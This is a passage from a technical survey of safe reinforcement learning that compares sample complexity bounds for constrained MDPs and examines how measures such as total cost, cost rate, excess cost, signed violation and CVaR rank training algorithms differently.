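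Comparing such bounds requires putting returns and costs on the same scale. A 2021 algorithm by Bai and four co-authors, also for strict feasibility, has a stated bound of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, but they scaled returns and costs to lie between 0 and 1, which makes their $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ smaller by a factor of $1-\gamma$. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that on the usual scale the exponent of $1-\gamma$ rises from 2 to 6, compared with 5 in their own bound.

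### Why no algorithm can avoid the price

A better algorithm might conceivably achieve strict feasibility with fewer samples. Vaswani and colleagues rule this out in the worst case. For $\gamma$ close to 1 and small enough $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, they prove that every algorithm that achieves strict feasibility with probability $1-\delta$ needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{SA\log(1/(4\delta))}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

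queries in some environment.

The proof constructs $SA+1$ almost identical environments. In each, the agent travels through a branching tree to one of $S+1$ sites. There it can enter a rewarding state, which would exceed the budget, or a safe state, which earns nothing and costs $\zeta$ less than the budget. The best policy goes to one site and mixes the two states, as the robot mixes its routes. In the base environment, site 0 is slightly better than the others. Each of the other $SA$ environments changes one action at a site other than site 0, making that site slightly better than site 0.

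The changes alter the cost by only about $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. When $\zeta$ is around 1, the reward available at the site also changes by far less than $\varepsilon$, so a learner without a budget could ignore the difference. With a strict budget, a slightly lower cost allows the policy to enter the rewarding state with a probability about $\varepsilon'/\zeta$ higher. That state is worth up to about $1/(1-\gamma)$ in return, so the best return rises by about $\varepsilon'/((1-\gamma)\zeta)=\varepsilon$. An algorithm that cannot distinguish the environments will therefore lose more than $\varepsilon$ in at least one of them.

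Detecting such a small change in one action takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon'^2)$ samples of that action. If an algorithm took fewer, its data would be nearly as likely in the changed environment as in the base one. Vaswani and colleagues show that it would make the base environment's choice in the changed environment with probability at least $3\delta$, which exceeds the allowed failure probability of $\delta$. Any of the $SA$ actions could be the changed one, so the algorithm has to sample all of them this often. Multiplying by $SA$ and substituting for $\varepsilon'$ gives the lower bound.

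### An example with numbers

The table gives the values of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ and $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, without constants or logarithms, for a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.99$. Returns and costs therefore lie between 0 and 100. With a budget of 25, a gap of 10 means that the safest policy has an expected cost of 15.

| Error $\varepsilon$ | Gap $\zeta$ | Queries, relaxed | Queries, strict |
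|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16 million | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | 5 | 16 million | 6.4 billion |
| 2.5 | 10 | 64 million | 6.4 billion |
| 2.5 | 5 | 64 million | 25.6 billion |

In the first row, strict feasibility multiplies the number of queries by 100. The margin in the proof sketch is only 0.0125, so the learner plans for a budget of 24.9875. Estimating the gap beforehand adds about 4 million queries, which is negligible compared with 1.6 billion.

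A user who cares more about the limit than about the last few units of return can use fewer queries by setting the budget to 24 and running the relaxed algorithm with $\varepsilon=1$, which takes 400 million queries. The returned policy's cost is then at most 25, with the usual probability. Its return is within 1 of the best policy for a budget of 24, but by the mixing argument that policy could be up to 10 below the best for a budget of 25. The guaranteed shortfall is therefore 11 instead of 5. Much of the extra queries needed for strict feasibility come from requiring a return close to the best that the full budget allows.

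### More constraints and other settings

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to $m$ constraints. Compared with the bounds for one constraint, the relaxed bound is larger by a factor of $m$ and the strict bound by a factor of $m^3$. The gap in the strict bound is the largest margin by which a single policy can stay within all the budgets at once.

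The relaxed bound grows faster with $m$ than the bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, which grows logarithmically. With several constraints, $\lambda$ becomes a list of $m$ fines, so the number of grid points the proof must cover grows exponentially with $m$. The bound contains the logarithm of that number, which grows in proportion to $m$. In exchange, the bound contains $S$ instead of $S^2$. Buckley and colleagues consider this a good trade for most applications, because people usually write constraints by hand and write far fewer of them than there are states. Both results are upper bounds, so neither proves that additional constraints require this many more samples. A better proof might reduce the relaxed bound's factor of $m^3$, which is 1,000 for ten constraints.

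The gap has the same effect when the learner maximises its average reward per step, without episodes or discounting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an upper bound for strict feasibility that also grows as $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. The algorithm again tightens the budget, this time by $\varepsilon\zeta/32$.

### Learning without a generative model

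All the bounds so far assume a generative model, which a robot learning in the real world does not have. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that learning without one need not raise the order of the bounds. In episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{episodes (relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\ \text{episodes (strict)}.$$

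The algorithm encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracting a bonus from their estimated cost. This makes these actions look more rewarding and safer than they do in the data. For strict feasibility, Liu and colleagues compensate by tightening the budget by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. The algorithm updates its estimated model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which keeps the number of models small enough for the proof to cover.

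Liu and colleagues convert bounds on the regret and the total signed violation into a guarantee for the mixture of all the policies used. In that total, episodes below the cost limit can cancel episodes above it. This cancellation is acceptable for bounding the mixture's average cost, but the resulting guarantee does not protect the robot during any particular episode. The algorithm also takes $\zeta$ as an input, so the user must know or estimate it first.

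The relaxed bound matches the lower bound for unconstrained learning. For the strict bound, Liu and colleagues use Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound for learning with a generative model, converted to episodes. A learner with a generative model can simulate episodes and run any online algorithm on them, so the lower bound also applies to online algorithms.

The two formulas match, but the relaxed one gives a number of episodes and the other gives a number of queries. With $H=100$, $\varepsilon=5$ and the same states and actions as in the table, the result is 16 million episodes, or 1.6 billion steps, compared with 16 million queries. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues let the transition probabilities change from step to step, so their learner has $H$ times as many probabilities to estimate.

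### Policy-gradient methods

The algorithms above keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Policy-gradient methods, which are closer to what practitioners use with neural networks, adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to improve it. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022) compiled the bounds below for these methods in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A softmax policy has one adjustable number for each action in each state, so it can come arbitrarily close to any policy. A general policy may be a neural network with far fewer parameters. The table omits the numbers of states and actions. For PMD-PD and PD-NAC, it also omits the dependence on $1-\gamma$, which the original papers do not give in detail.

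| Algorithm | Policy | Order of samples | Violation allowed | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | softmax | $1/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | order $\varepsilon$ | yes |
| CRPO | softmax | $1/((1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^4)$ | order $\varepsilon$ | yes |
| PMD-PD | softmax | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | none | no |
| PD-NAC | softmax | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | none | no |
| NPG-PD | general | $1/((1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^6)$ | order $\varepsilon$ | yes |
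| CRPO | general | $1/((1-\gamma)^{13}\varepsilon^6)$ | order $\varepsilon$ | yes |
| C-NPG-PDA (preprint) | general | $1/((1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4)$ | none | listed as no |
| C-NPG-PDA (conference version) | general | $1/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^4)$ | none | listed as no |

Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by 4 when the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, by 16 for $1/\varepsilon^4$ and by 64 for $1/\varepsilon^6$. For general policies, Mondal and Aggarwal's PD-ANPG algorithm (2024) later reduced the growth to $1/\varepsilon^2$, while allowing constraint violations of up to $\varepsilon$.

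NPG-PD is a Lagrangian method, whereas CRPO updates the policy without a Lagrange multiplier. C-NPG-PDA, the algorithm of Bai and colleagues, adds a tightened budget to the Lagrangian method. It reaches zero violation, and the number of samples it needs grows with a smaller power of $1/\varepsilon$ than for the two earlier methods for general policies. This is consistent with strict feasibility requiring more samples, because the earlier methods were far from the lower bound. Bai and colleagues found that an improved analysis lowers the power from 6 to 4 even without tightening.

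The two versions of the paper have different powers of $1-\gamma$: 8 in the preprint and 6 in the conference version, Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2023). With $\gamma=0.99$, they differ by a factor of 10,000. A likely reason is that the preprint derives an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the conference version assumes a bound and can treat it as a constant. The conference version explains that the usual proof of such a bound fails for general policies.

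The last column is also unclear for C-NPG-PDA. Both versions list the algorithm as working without a generative model, but the preprint's procedure for estimating values lists access to one as an input.

### What the bounds do not predict about deep learning

These bounds cannot be used to predict how many steps a neural network will need, partly because of their constants. The table of examples gives 16 million queries for relaxed feasibility with $\varepsilon=5$. With the same numbers and $\delta=0.01$, the explicit constants in the proof by Vaswani and colleagues give about five trillion. Those constants were chosen for convenience in the proof, and the algorithm might do well with far fewer queries.

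Another reason is the number of states. A robot with 20 sensors, each read at only ten levels, has $10^{20}$ states. Neural networks can still learn such tasks because what they learn in one state carries over to similar ones, so a bound proportional to $S$ doesn't predict how many samples they need. The lower bound comes from environments where learning about one action doesn't help with another, and where the best policy depends on a tiny difference that could be anywhere.

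The ratio between the strict and relaxed bounds, $H^2/\zeta^2$, is also unsafe to extrapolate to actual training runs. In Safety Gym, with 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25, the gap $\zeta$ is at most 25, so the ratio is at least 1,600. But a training run of ten million steps would not necessarily need 16 billion to reach strict feasibility. For example, if the best policy without a budget already has a cost well below the limit, small errors in cost don't affect feasibility.

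The bounds for general policies do not depend on the number of states, but they require other assumptions. Bai and colleagues assume that changing the parameters in any direction has some minimum effect on the policy. They give policies with normally distributed actions and a linear mean as an example. Many neural networks violate this assumption because some combined changes to their weights cancel out and leave the policy unchanged. They also allow for an error due to the limited range of policies that the network can represent. More samples do not reduce this error, and nobody can calculate it in advance for a real robot.

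## Cost complexity and how it is counted

None of the sample complexity bounds above limits the harm done during training, so an algorithm can satisfy all of them and still crash a robot in every training episode. Cost complexity measures this harm, but researchers in safe reinforcement learning have no agreed definition of it and rarely use the term. They instead report regret, the number of violations or a cost rate, and these measures can rank the same algorithms differently.

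### A term from bandit problems

Cost complexity has a precise meaning in the multi-armed bandit, a simpler problem than safe reinforcement learning. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. Its sample complexity is the number of picks it needs to identify, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the arm with the highest average reward. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (2023) lets the learner choose between cheap, rough measurements of an arm and expensive, accurate ones. Because these measurements differ in cost, the paper replaces sample complexity with cost complexity, the total cost of the measurements the learner takes to identify the best arm.

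*Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) proves a lower bound on expected cumulative cost. When the allowed chance of failure $\delta$ is small, the bound is about $T^*\log(1/\delta)$, where $T^*$ depends on the particular set of arms. Reducing $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% therefore doubles the bound.

Lowering the total cost can take more samples, so cost complexity is not just sample complexity in other units. Suppose a robot has to find out which of two grips holds a part more firmly. Each trial of the first grip does 1 unit of damage, each trial of the second does 9, and the results are equally noisy. With $n_1$ trials of the first grip and $n_2$ of the second, the uncertainty about the difference depends on $1/n_1+1/n_2$. Trying each grip 150 times takes 300 trials and does 1,500 units of damage. Trying the first grip 300 times and the second 100 times gives the same precision with 400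 trials and 1,200 units of damage.

The robot in this example knows in advance how much damage each trial does, but a safe reinforcement learning agent usually has to discover which actions are harmful, partly by taking them. The bandit problem has a milder version of this difficulty. The lower bound in *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* excludes the cost of discovering which level of accuracy is most efficient for each arm, and that cost appears only in the upper bound for an actual algorithm.

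### A definition for safe reinforcement learning

The bandit definition carries over if cost means harm instead of price. Fix a standard for the returned policy $\hat\pi$, for example a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible policy and an expected cost within the budget. Let $N$ be the number of environment steps the algorithm takes before it returns $\hat\pi$. Its cost complexity is then the smallest $B$ for which

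$$\Pr\Big(\hat\pi\ \text{meets the standard and}\ \sum_{t=1}^{N}c_t\le B\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

in every environment of a given size. If the cost of a step is at most 1, the cost complexity cannot exceed the sample complexity in steps. It can be far smaller, because most steps may do no harm.

In a single training run, the total cost of reaching the return target equals the number of steps multiplied by the average cost per step, so an algorithm can reduce it by learning faster or by acting more safely. Learner C, for example, reaches the target in 300,000 steps, while A takes 800,000. But C's average cost per step is 0.068 and A's is 0.025, so C has a slightly higher total cost.

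Theorists more often use regret. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, has a subsection on efficiency metrics that defines two kinds. Performance regret adds up the shortfall in return. Constraint violation regret adds up the expected cost above the budget:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

This differs from cost complexity in two ways. It covers a fixed number of episodes $K$ instead of stopping when the agent reaches a standard, and it ignores cost within the budget. Simão also counts only the positive part of the shortfall in return. If the best feasible policy has a return of 50, and an agent exceeds the budget to get a return of 80 in one episode, then gets 20 in the next, its performance regret is 30 rather than zero.

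Both definitions follow *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) by Efroni and colleagues, who contrast such sums with ones in which low-cost episodes cancel high-cost ones. Their notation can mislead readers used to Safety Gym, because $c$ is the quantity the agent tries to minimise, which replaces the reward, and $d$ is the harm that the constraints limit.

In much of machine learning, cost also means computing effort. Wachi, Wei and Sui describe SPO-LF, an algorithm for safe exploration, as more efficient than earlier methods in "sample complexity and computational cost". Cost here refers to the computer's work, not harm to the robot. Computational cost and safety cost can change independently. For example, when soft actor-critic reuses a stored transition, it does more computation but incurs no further safety cost.

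### Four measures and three learners

Let $C_k$ be the cost an agent incurs in episode $k$, $T_k$ the number of steps in that episode, and $K$ the number of episodes in the run. Let $\tau$ be the episode in which the agent first reaches the return target. The table shows four measures for the three invented learners, with the budget $d=25$.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
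| Total cost | $\sum_{k=1}^{K}C_k$ | 25,000 | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| Cost rate | $\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k\,/\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k$ | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Excess cost | $\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,C_k-d)$ | 0 | 12,500 | 15,000 |
| Cost to target | $\sum_{k=1}^{\tau}C_k$ | 20,000 | 15,000 | 20,500 |

Learner C is the safest by total cost and cost rate, learner A by excess cost, and learner B by cost to target. Someone could therefore make any of the three rank first by choosing the measure that favors it.

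Whether C has the lowest total cost depends on when the experiment stops. After 800 episodes, C has incurred 23,000, while A and B have incurred 20,000 each. After 950, all three have incurred 23,750. C finishes with the lowest total only because it incurs 5 per episode over the last 50 episodes, while A and B average 25.

Cost to target avoids this dependence on the length of the run, but it ignores everything after the target. It leaves out both C's remaining 700 episodes, at a cost of only 5 each, and B's continuing swings between 0 and 50. This omission matters if the machine goes on learning, because the later episodes are part of the harm, but not if the user stops training at the target and installs the policy.

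The definition of the target affects the ranking too. If B must also be within budget when it reaches the target, its cost to target is still 15,000, because the extra episode adds no cost. If B must stay within budget afterwards, its cost to target is infinite. A then ranks first, because its cost of 20,000 and C's cost of 20,500 do not change.

Counting only successful runs understates cost, just as it understates the number of samples used. In the earlier example, algorithm X succeeded in six of its ten runs, each time after 2 million steps, and used 52 million steps in all. Algorithm Y always succeeded after 4 million steps. Suppose both incur a cost of 0.025 per step. Among successful runs, X has a cost to target of 50,000, half of Y's 100,000. But when the cost of X's failed runs is included, its total cost divided by its six successes is about 217,000, more than twice Y's figure.

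### The argument for cost rate

In 2019, researchers had no common way to compare safety during training. According to Ray and colleagues, some compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods whose cost exceeded the limit less often or by less. Others counted how many times the agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues favoured counting and chose the cost rate as their measure, though they called this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial".

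For runs of equal length in which every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe steps. Some use this to argue for the cost rate, but it supports total cost equally well, because dividing the totals by the same number of steps does not change their order.

Unlike the total, the rate allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It is also easier to interpret, since 0.025 means one unsafe step in 40. But Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run can average away early harm. C's average cost per episode, for example, is 100 after 200 episodes, 43 after 500 and 24 after 1,000, and it would fall to 8.8 if C trained for 5,000. The first 200 episodes would still have caused 20,000 units of harm. The rate is therefore least reliable for comparing runs of different lengths, even though allowing such comparisons is its advantage over the total.

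Ray and colleagues also argue that equal amounts of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk, so a measure should include all cost, even cost within the budget. This is persuasive for collisions with people, because the 25th collision in an episode does as much harm as the 26th. It is less persuasive for a motor that tolerates a certain amount of heat and wears out only above it. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, which they identify with the budget, and that reducing cost beyond that point makes a system no safer in any useful sense. If they are right, cost within the budget does no meaningful harm, and it is hard to see why a measure of harm should include it.

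Finally, the rate has a simple connection to the budget. If $\rho_c$ is the cost rate and $T_{\text{ep}}$ the average length of an episode, the average training episode was within budget when

$$\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}}\le d .$$

With episodes of 1,000 steps, the left side is 25 for A and B and 24 for C, so all three satisfy the condition. Yet half of B's episodes cost twice the budget, and C's first 200 episodes each cost four times the budget. The condition limits only the average cost across episodes, which is a much weaker requirement than keeping every policy within budget.

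When episodes vary in length, cost per step and cost per episode can rank policies differently. In the benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues, an episode ends early if a walking robot falls over. Suppose one robot always falls after 100 steps with a cost of 5, and another walks all 1,000 steps with a cost of 25. The first has twice the cost per step (0.05 against 0.025) but only a fifth of the cost per episode. Which is safer depends on whether the user cares about harm per hour of operation or harm per task. A budget per episode limits harm per task.

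### Why oscillation escapes the cost rate

The other weakness that Ray and colleagues concede is that the rate does not reflect oscillation. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as one with a constant cost, although they consider the swinging run clearly worse. Runs A and B are an example.

Such swings are common. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains how the ordinary Lagrangian method produces them. The fine $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the budget, so it is highest when the cost comes back down to the budget, and it pushes the cost further down. The fine then falls until the cost has climbed back to the budget. At that point the fine is at its lowest, and the cost overshoots again. The fine therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern throughout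 training in a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200. They reduced the swings by making the fine respond to the current cost and its rate of change as well as to accumulated overspending.

Because of how the fine is updated, the same cost rate can result from small or large swings. Each update changes $\lambda$ by $\eta(J_c-d)$. Over a complete cycle, $\lambda$ returns to its starting value, so if it never reaches its floor of zero, the changes add up to zero and the average of $J_c$ over the cycle equals $d$. If every update also uses the same number of training episodes, the condition $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}}\le d$ holds with equality, whether the cost swings between 20 and 30 or between 0 and 50.

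### The argument for counting only the excess

Learner A meets the budget in every episode, yet it ties for the worst total cost. This is the main argument for measuring excess cost instead. Whoever set the budget at 25 accepted that much cost in exchange for performance, and a measure that counts it as failure favors agents that are more cautious than required.

A policy that stays far below its cost budget can earn a lower return. Tomilin and colleagues compared two Lagrangian methods: SACLag, which is built on soft actor-critic, and PPOLag, which is built on proximal policy optimization. SACLag's final policy had a cost of 5.4 on a navigation task and 0.4 on a task that limits a four-legged robot's speed. PPOLag used most of the budget of 25 on both tasks and earned a higher return. SACLag's final policies rank better by total cost, but neither method has any excess cost because both stayed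 within the budget, so a comparison by excess cost and then return favors PPOLag.

Excess cost is also what many algorithms try to reduce. Stooke and colleagues aim to maximise the return while ideally keeping every policy during training within the budget, and they describe their controller's task as driving $\max(0,J_c-d)$ to zero. They acknowledge that in practice people often accept some violations in exchange for better performance, for example when the budget already includes a safety margin.

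For their benchmark CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues turned the excess into a score called cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(b-a)}\int_a^b\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt .$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the cost per episode in an evaluation of the policy after $t$ training steps, and training runs from step $a$ to step $b$. Dividing by $b-a$ gives the average excess, and dividing by $d$ expresses it as a fraction of the budget. If the evaluation costs equaled the costs in the learners' training episodes, A would score 0, B would score $12{,}500/25{,}000=0.5$, and C would score 0.6.

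The score reflects harm during training that cannot be seen in the final policies. Tomilin and colleagues applied it to PPOLag and three other methods: PPOPID, which uses the improved fine of Stooke and colleagues; P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent breaks the constraint; and FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy. On a task where a two-legged robot has to walk below a speed limit, all four ended within budget, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training. P3O's score on this task was above 1, so its evaluated cost exceeded the budget by more than 25 per episode on average. PPOPID scored lower than PPOLag on every task where either broke the budget, as its design would suggest, but the difference between them was small at the end of training.

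On two of the eight tasks, all four methods had zero excess cost, so that measure could not distinguish them. The cost limit on those tasks was too loose to matter, since even an algorithm that ignored cost ended within it. Total cost might still have distinguished the methods.

Cumulative violation has the same weakness as cost rate because it is divided by the length of training. If C trained for 5,000 episodes, its score would fall from 0.6 to 0.12, while its total excess would stay at 15,000. Scores from runs of different lengths are therefore not comparable without a correction. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparisons by giving every method the same number of steps.

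A more basic objection to excess cost is that it depends on a budget someone chose. The next table shows the excess for the same three cost histories under other budgets.

| Budget $d$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| 25 | 0 | 12,500 | 15,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The events are the same in every row. With a budget of 100, all three learners have no excess cost, including C, which had 100 unsafe steps in each of its first 200 episodes. With a budget of zero, excess cost equals total cost, and CumViol is undefined because its formula divides by $d$. The better measure depends on whether cost within the budget is harmless or merely tolerated. Heat in a motor may be harmless within the budget, in which case excess cost is the better measure. When each unit of cost is an injury, the budget is only the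 number of injuries someone was prepared to accept, so the total should be reported as well.

### Costs incurred and costs evaluated

The $\hat C(t)$ in the formula for cumulative violation comes from evaluation, in which the experimenter runs the current policy separately and records its cost. Ray and colleagues insist that a measure of safety during training should cover all of the agent's experience, not just test episodes. Costs recorded in evaluation and in training can differ considerably because the agent may behave differently in the two settings.

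Exploration is the main reason an agent can incur more cost in training than in evaluation. Soft actor-critic, for example, rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, and other methods add random actions to whatever the policy recommends. Experimenters often switch this randomness off in evaluation to see what the agent has learned. Suppose a policy evaluated without random actions has a cost of 15 per episode, within a budget of 25. In training, the agent takes a random action in 5% of its steps, or 50 times in an episode of 1,000 steps, and 20 of those actions each cause one unsafe step. Its cost is then about 35 per training episode. Over 1,000 episodes, it exceeds the budget by a total of about 10,000, although the excess calculated from evaluation is zero.

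Evaluation can also overstate the harm done in training. Wendl and colleagues trained a race car with a cautious baseline that took over when the car came close to exceeding its budget. Evaluating the learned policy without the baseline could show violations that never happened on the track.

The timing of evaluations can also cause error, because each evaluation measures only the policy at that moment. If learner B alternates between a policy with cost 0 and one with cost 50, evaluating the policies from episodes 1, 11, 21 and so on always gives a cost of 0, and therefore a cumulative violation of 0. Starting from episode 2 instead always gives a cost of 50 and a cumulative violation of 1. The correct value is 0.5. Real training curves are less regular, but a brief spike in cost can still fall between two evaluations.

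The cost an agent incurs also differs by chance from the expected cost of its policy, but this difference matters less in totals over long periods. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) defines violations from the costs of the states and actions the agent actually visits. Its proof separately bounds the difference between these realised costs and the long-term average costs of the policies in use. If a single policy has a cost of 0 or 50 with equal probability in each episode, its expected total over 1,000 episodes is 25,000, with a standard deviation of about 790, or 3%. The total from training is therefore a good estimate of the expected total for the behaviour the agent used. More episodes do not remove the gap caused by exploration, because the agent behaves differently during training.

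Random variation between episodes does not average out in excess cost, however. The same policy is feasible, so its constraint violation regret is zero. But half of its episodes cost 50, so the excess calculated episode by episode is about 12,500. Averaging the cost over many evaluation episodes before subtracting the budget removes most of this effect. With 128 episodes, the average excess would be about 0.9 per episode instead of 12.5. An excess cost is ambiguous unless the paper says whether it subtracted the budget from the cost of single episodes or from an estimate of the policy's expected cost.

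Evaluation can show whether a policy is feasible, but the experimenter has to add up the costs from training to measure the harm an algorithm did while learning. This takes no additional runs, since the environment already returns a cost at every step. If several copies of a robot train in parallel, the total includes the costs of all the copies.

Testing one of A's policies over 128 episodes on a real machine would incur a cost of about 3,200, nearly 13% of the total cost of A's training run. A cost complexity meant to describe damage to a real robot has to include the cost of those episodes, even though the agent learns nothing from them.

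## What a single cost figure leaves out

Excess cost counts an episode within the budget as zero. Many theoretical papers instead use the signed violation, which subtracts the budget from each episode's cost and sums the results, including negative ones. With a budget of 25, learner C's first 200 episodes contribute $200\times75=15{,}000$ and its other 800 contribute $800\times(-20)=-16{,}000$. The total is −1,000, while A and B both total zero. C therefore scores as the safest of the three, although 200 of its episodes cost four times the budget.

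### Signed and positive violation

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a soft and a hard sum over the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ that an agent uses in training. The soft sum is the signed violation, $\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_c(\pi_k)-d)$. The hard sum is Simão's constraint violation regret, which keeps only the positive parts, so a cautious episode cannot offset a dangerous one. If an agent alternates between the two, its soft sum can be zero while its hard sum grows for as long as it runs. Yu and colleagues add that even a slowly growing hard sum is unacceptable where a single violation can cause serious damage. They require the hard sum to be zero, which means that every policy used in training is feasible.

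A small signed sum is easy to achieve. In the Lagrangian method, the fine $\lambda$ rises by at least $\eta(J_c-d)$ at each update, and by more when the floor at zero stops it from falling. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero and the algorithm updates it after every episode, using the exact expected cost. Adding up the updates gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta},$$

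where $\lambda_{K+1}$ is the fine after the last episode. With $\eta=0.01$ and a fine that never exceeds 10, the signed violation never exceeds 1,000, however long the run lasts and however widely the cost swings. The bound follows from the bookkeeping of the fine and says nothing about any particular episode.

The signed sum is still enough to bound the average cost of a mixture of all the policies, as in Liu and colleagues' guarantee. But deploying that mixture after training does not undo what happened in C's first 200 episodes.

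### Dangerous episodes under a safe average

The hard sum can also miss high-cost episodes, because $J_c$ is already an average over episodes. With $d=25$, for example, a policy that costs 200 in every tenth episode and nothing in the others averages 20, so it is feasible and adds nothing to the sum. By Markov's inequality, a feasible policy can cost $m$ times the budget in up to one episode in $m$, so a quarter of its episodes can cost 100.

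A step-wise constraint sets a limit at each step instead. In Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, every state $s$ has a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold $\kappa$. The violation in training is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\big(0,\;c(s_h^k)-\kappa\big),$$

where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. Suppose $\kappa=0.3$ and a four-step episode has costs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is 1.2, which exactly meets an episode budget of $4\times0.3$, but the step-wise violation is 0.6. With costs of only 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym, every unsafe step adds the same amount, $1-\kappa$. The sum then ranks algorithms exactly as total cost does, so it adds information only where costs have degrees.

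Xiong and colleagues call a policy feasible only if it has zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Such a policy must also avoid states that are not yet unsafe but leave no safe action. For example, a car travelling too fast to stop before a wall can no longer avoid hitting it. To find these states, a planner works backwards from the last step, marking the unsafe states, then every state in which each available action has some chance of leading to a marked one, and repeating. If the starting state ends up marked, no feasible policy exists. This can easily happen in a noisy environment. If a gust has any chance of blowing a drone into a wall from every position, the procedure marks every state. An agent that knows nothing about its environment also cannot meet the standard during training. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues begins by treating every action as safe and learns which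 states to avoid partly by entering them.

A chance constraint tolerates a small probability $\alpha$ of failure:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t>d\Big)\le\alpha .$$

The policy that incurs a cost of 200 in every tenth episode satisfies this constraint for $\alpha=0.1$ but not for $\alpha=0.05$. The zero-probability rule of Xiong and colleagues is a chance constraint on entering an unsafe state, with $\alpha=0$. A chance constraint doesn't account for how bad the failures are. A policy that incurs no cost in 96% of episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other 4% passes at $\alpha=0.05$, but its expected cost of 40 exceeds the ordinary budget.

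Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes account of both the frequency and the size of bad outcomes. Let $C$ be the cost of an episode and $F$ its cumulative distribution function, so that $F(z)$ is the probability of a cost of at most $z$. Then

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C)=F^{-1}(1-\alpha),\qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,C \mid C\ge\text{VaR}_\alpha(C)\,\big].$$

The first quantity is the cost at which the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes begins, and the second is the average cost within that share. For the policy that costs 0 or 200, both equal 200 at $\alpha=0.05$. When many episodes have the same cost, the conditional formula can include more than the worst share. At $\alpha=0.2$, it gives 20 for this policy because the tail begins at a cost of 0 and includes every episode. The term usually means the average over exactly the worst fifth, which is 100.

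Requiring $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ is stricter than both earlier conditions. The average cost of the worst episodes is never below the average over all episodes, so a policy that meets this requirement also meets the ordinary budget. The lowest cost among those worst episodes is also at most $d$, so the policy exceeds $d$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

Comparing algorithms on their worst episodes can give a different result from comparing their mean costs. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) tests several algorithms on a navigation task with a cost budget of 25. After training, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds the cost limit into each policy update, had a mean episode cost of 42.6, and SACLag had one of 57.1. In the worst half of episodes, the averages were 85.2 for CPO and 83.0 for SACLag. CPO's figure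 is exactly twice its mean, so the other half of its episodes had zero cost. With three seeds and ten test episodes each, the difference of 2.2 is not evidence that CPO is worse in the worst half, but the apparent advantage CPO had in mean cost is absent there.

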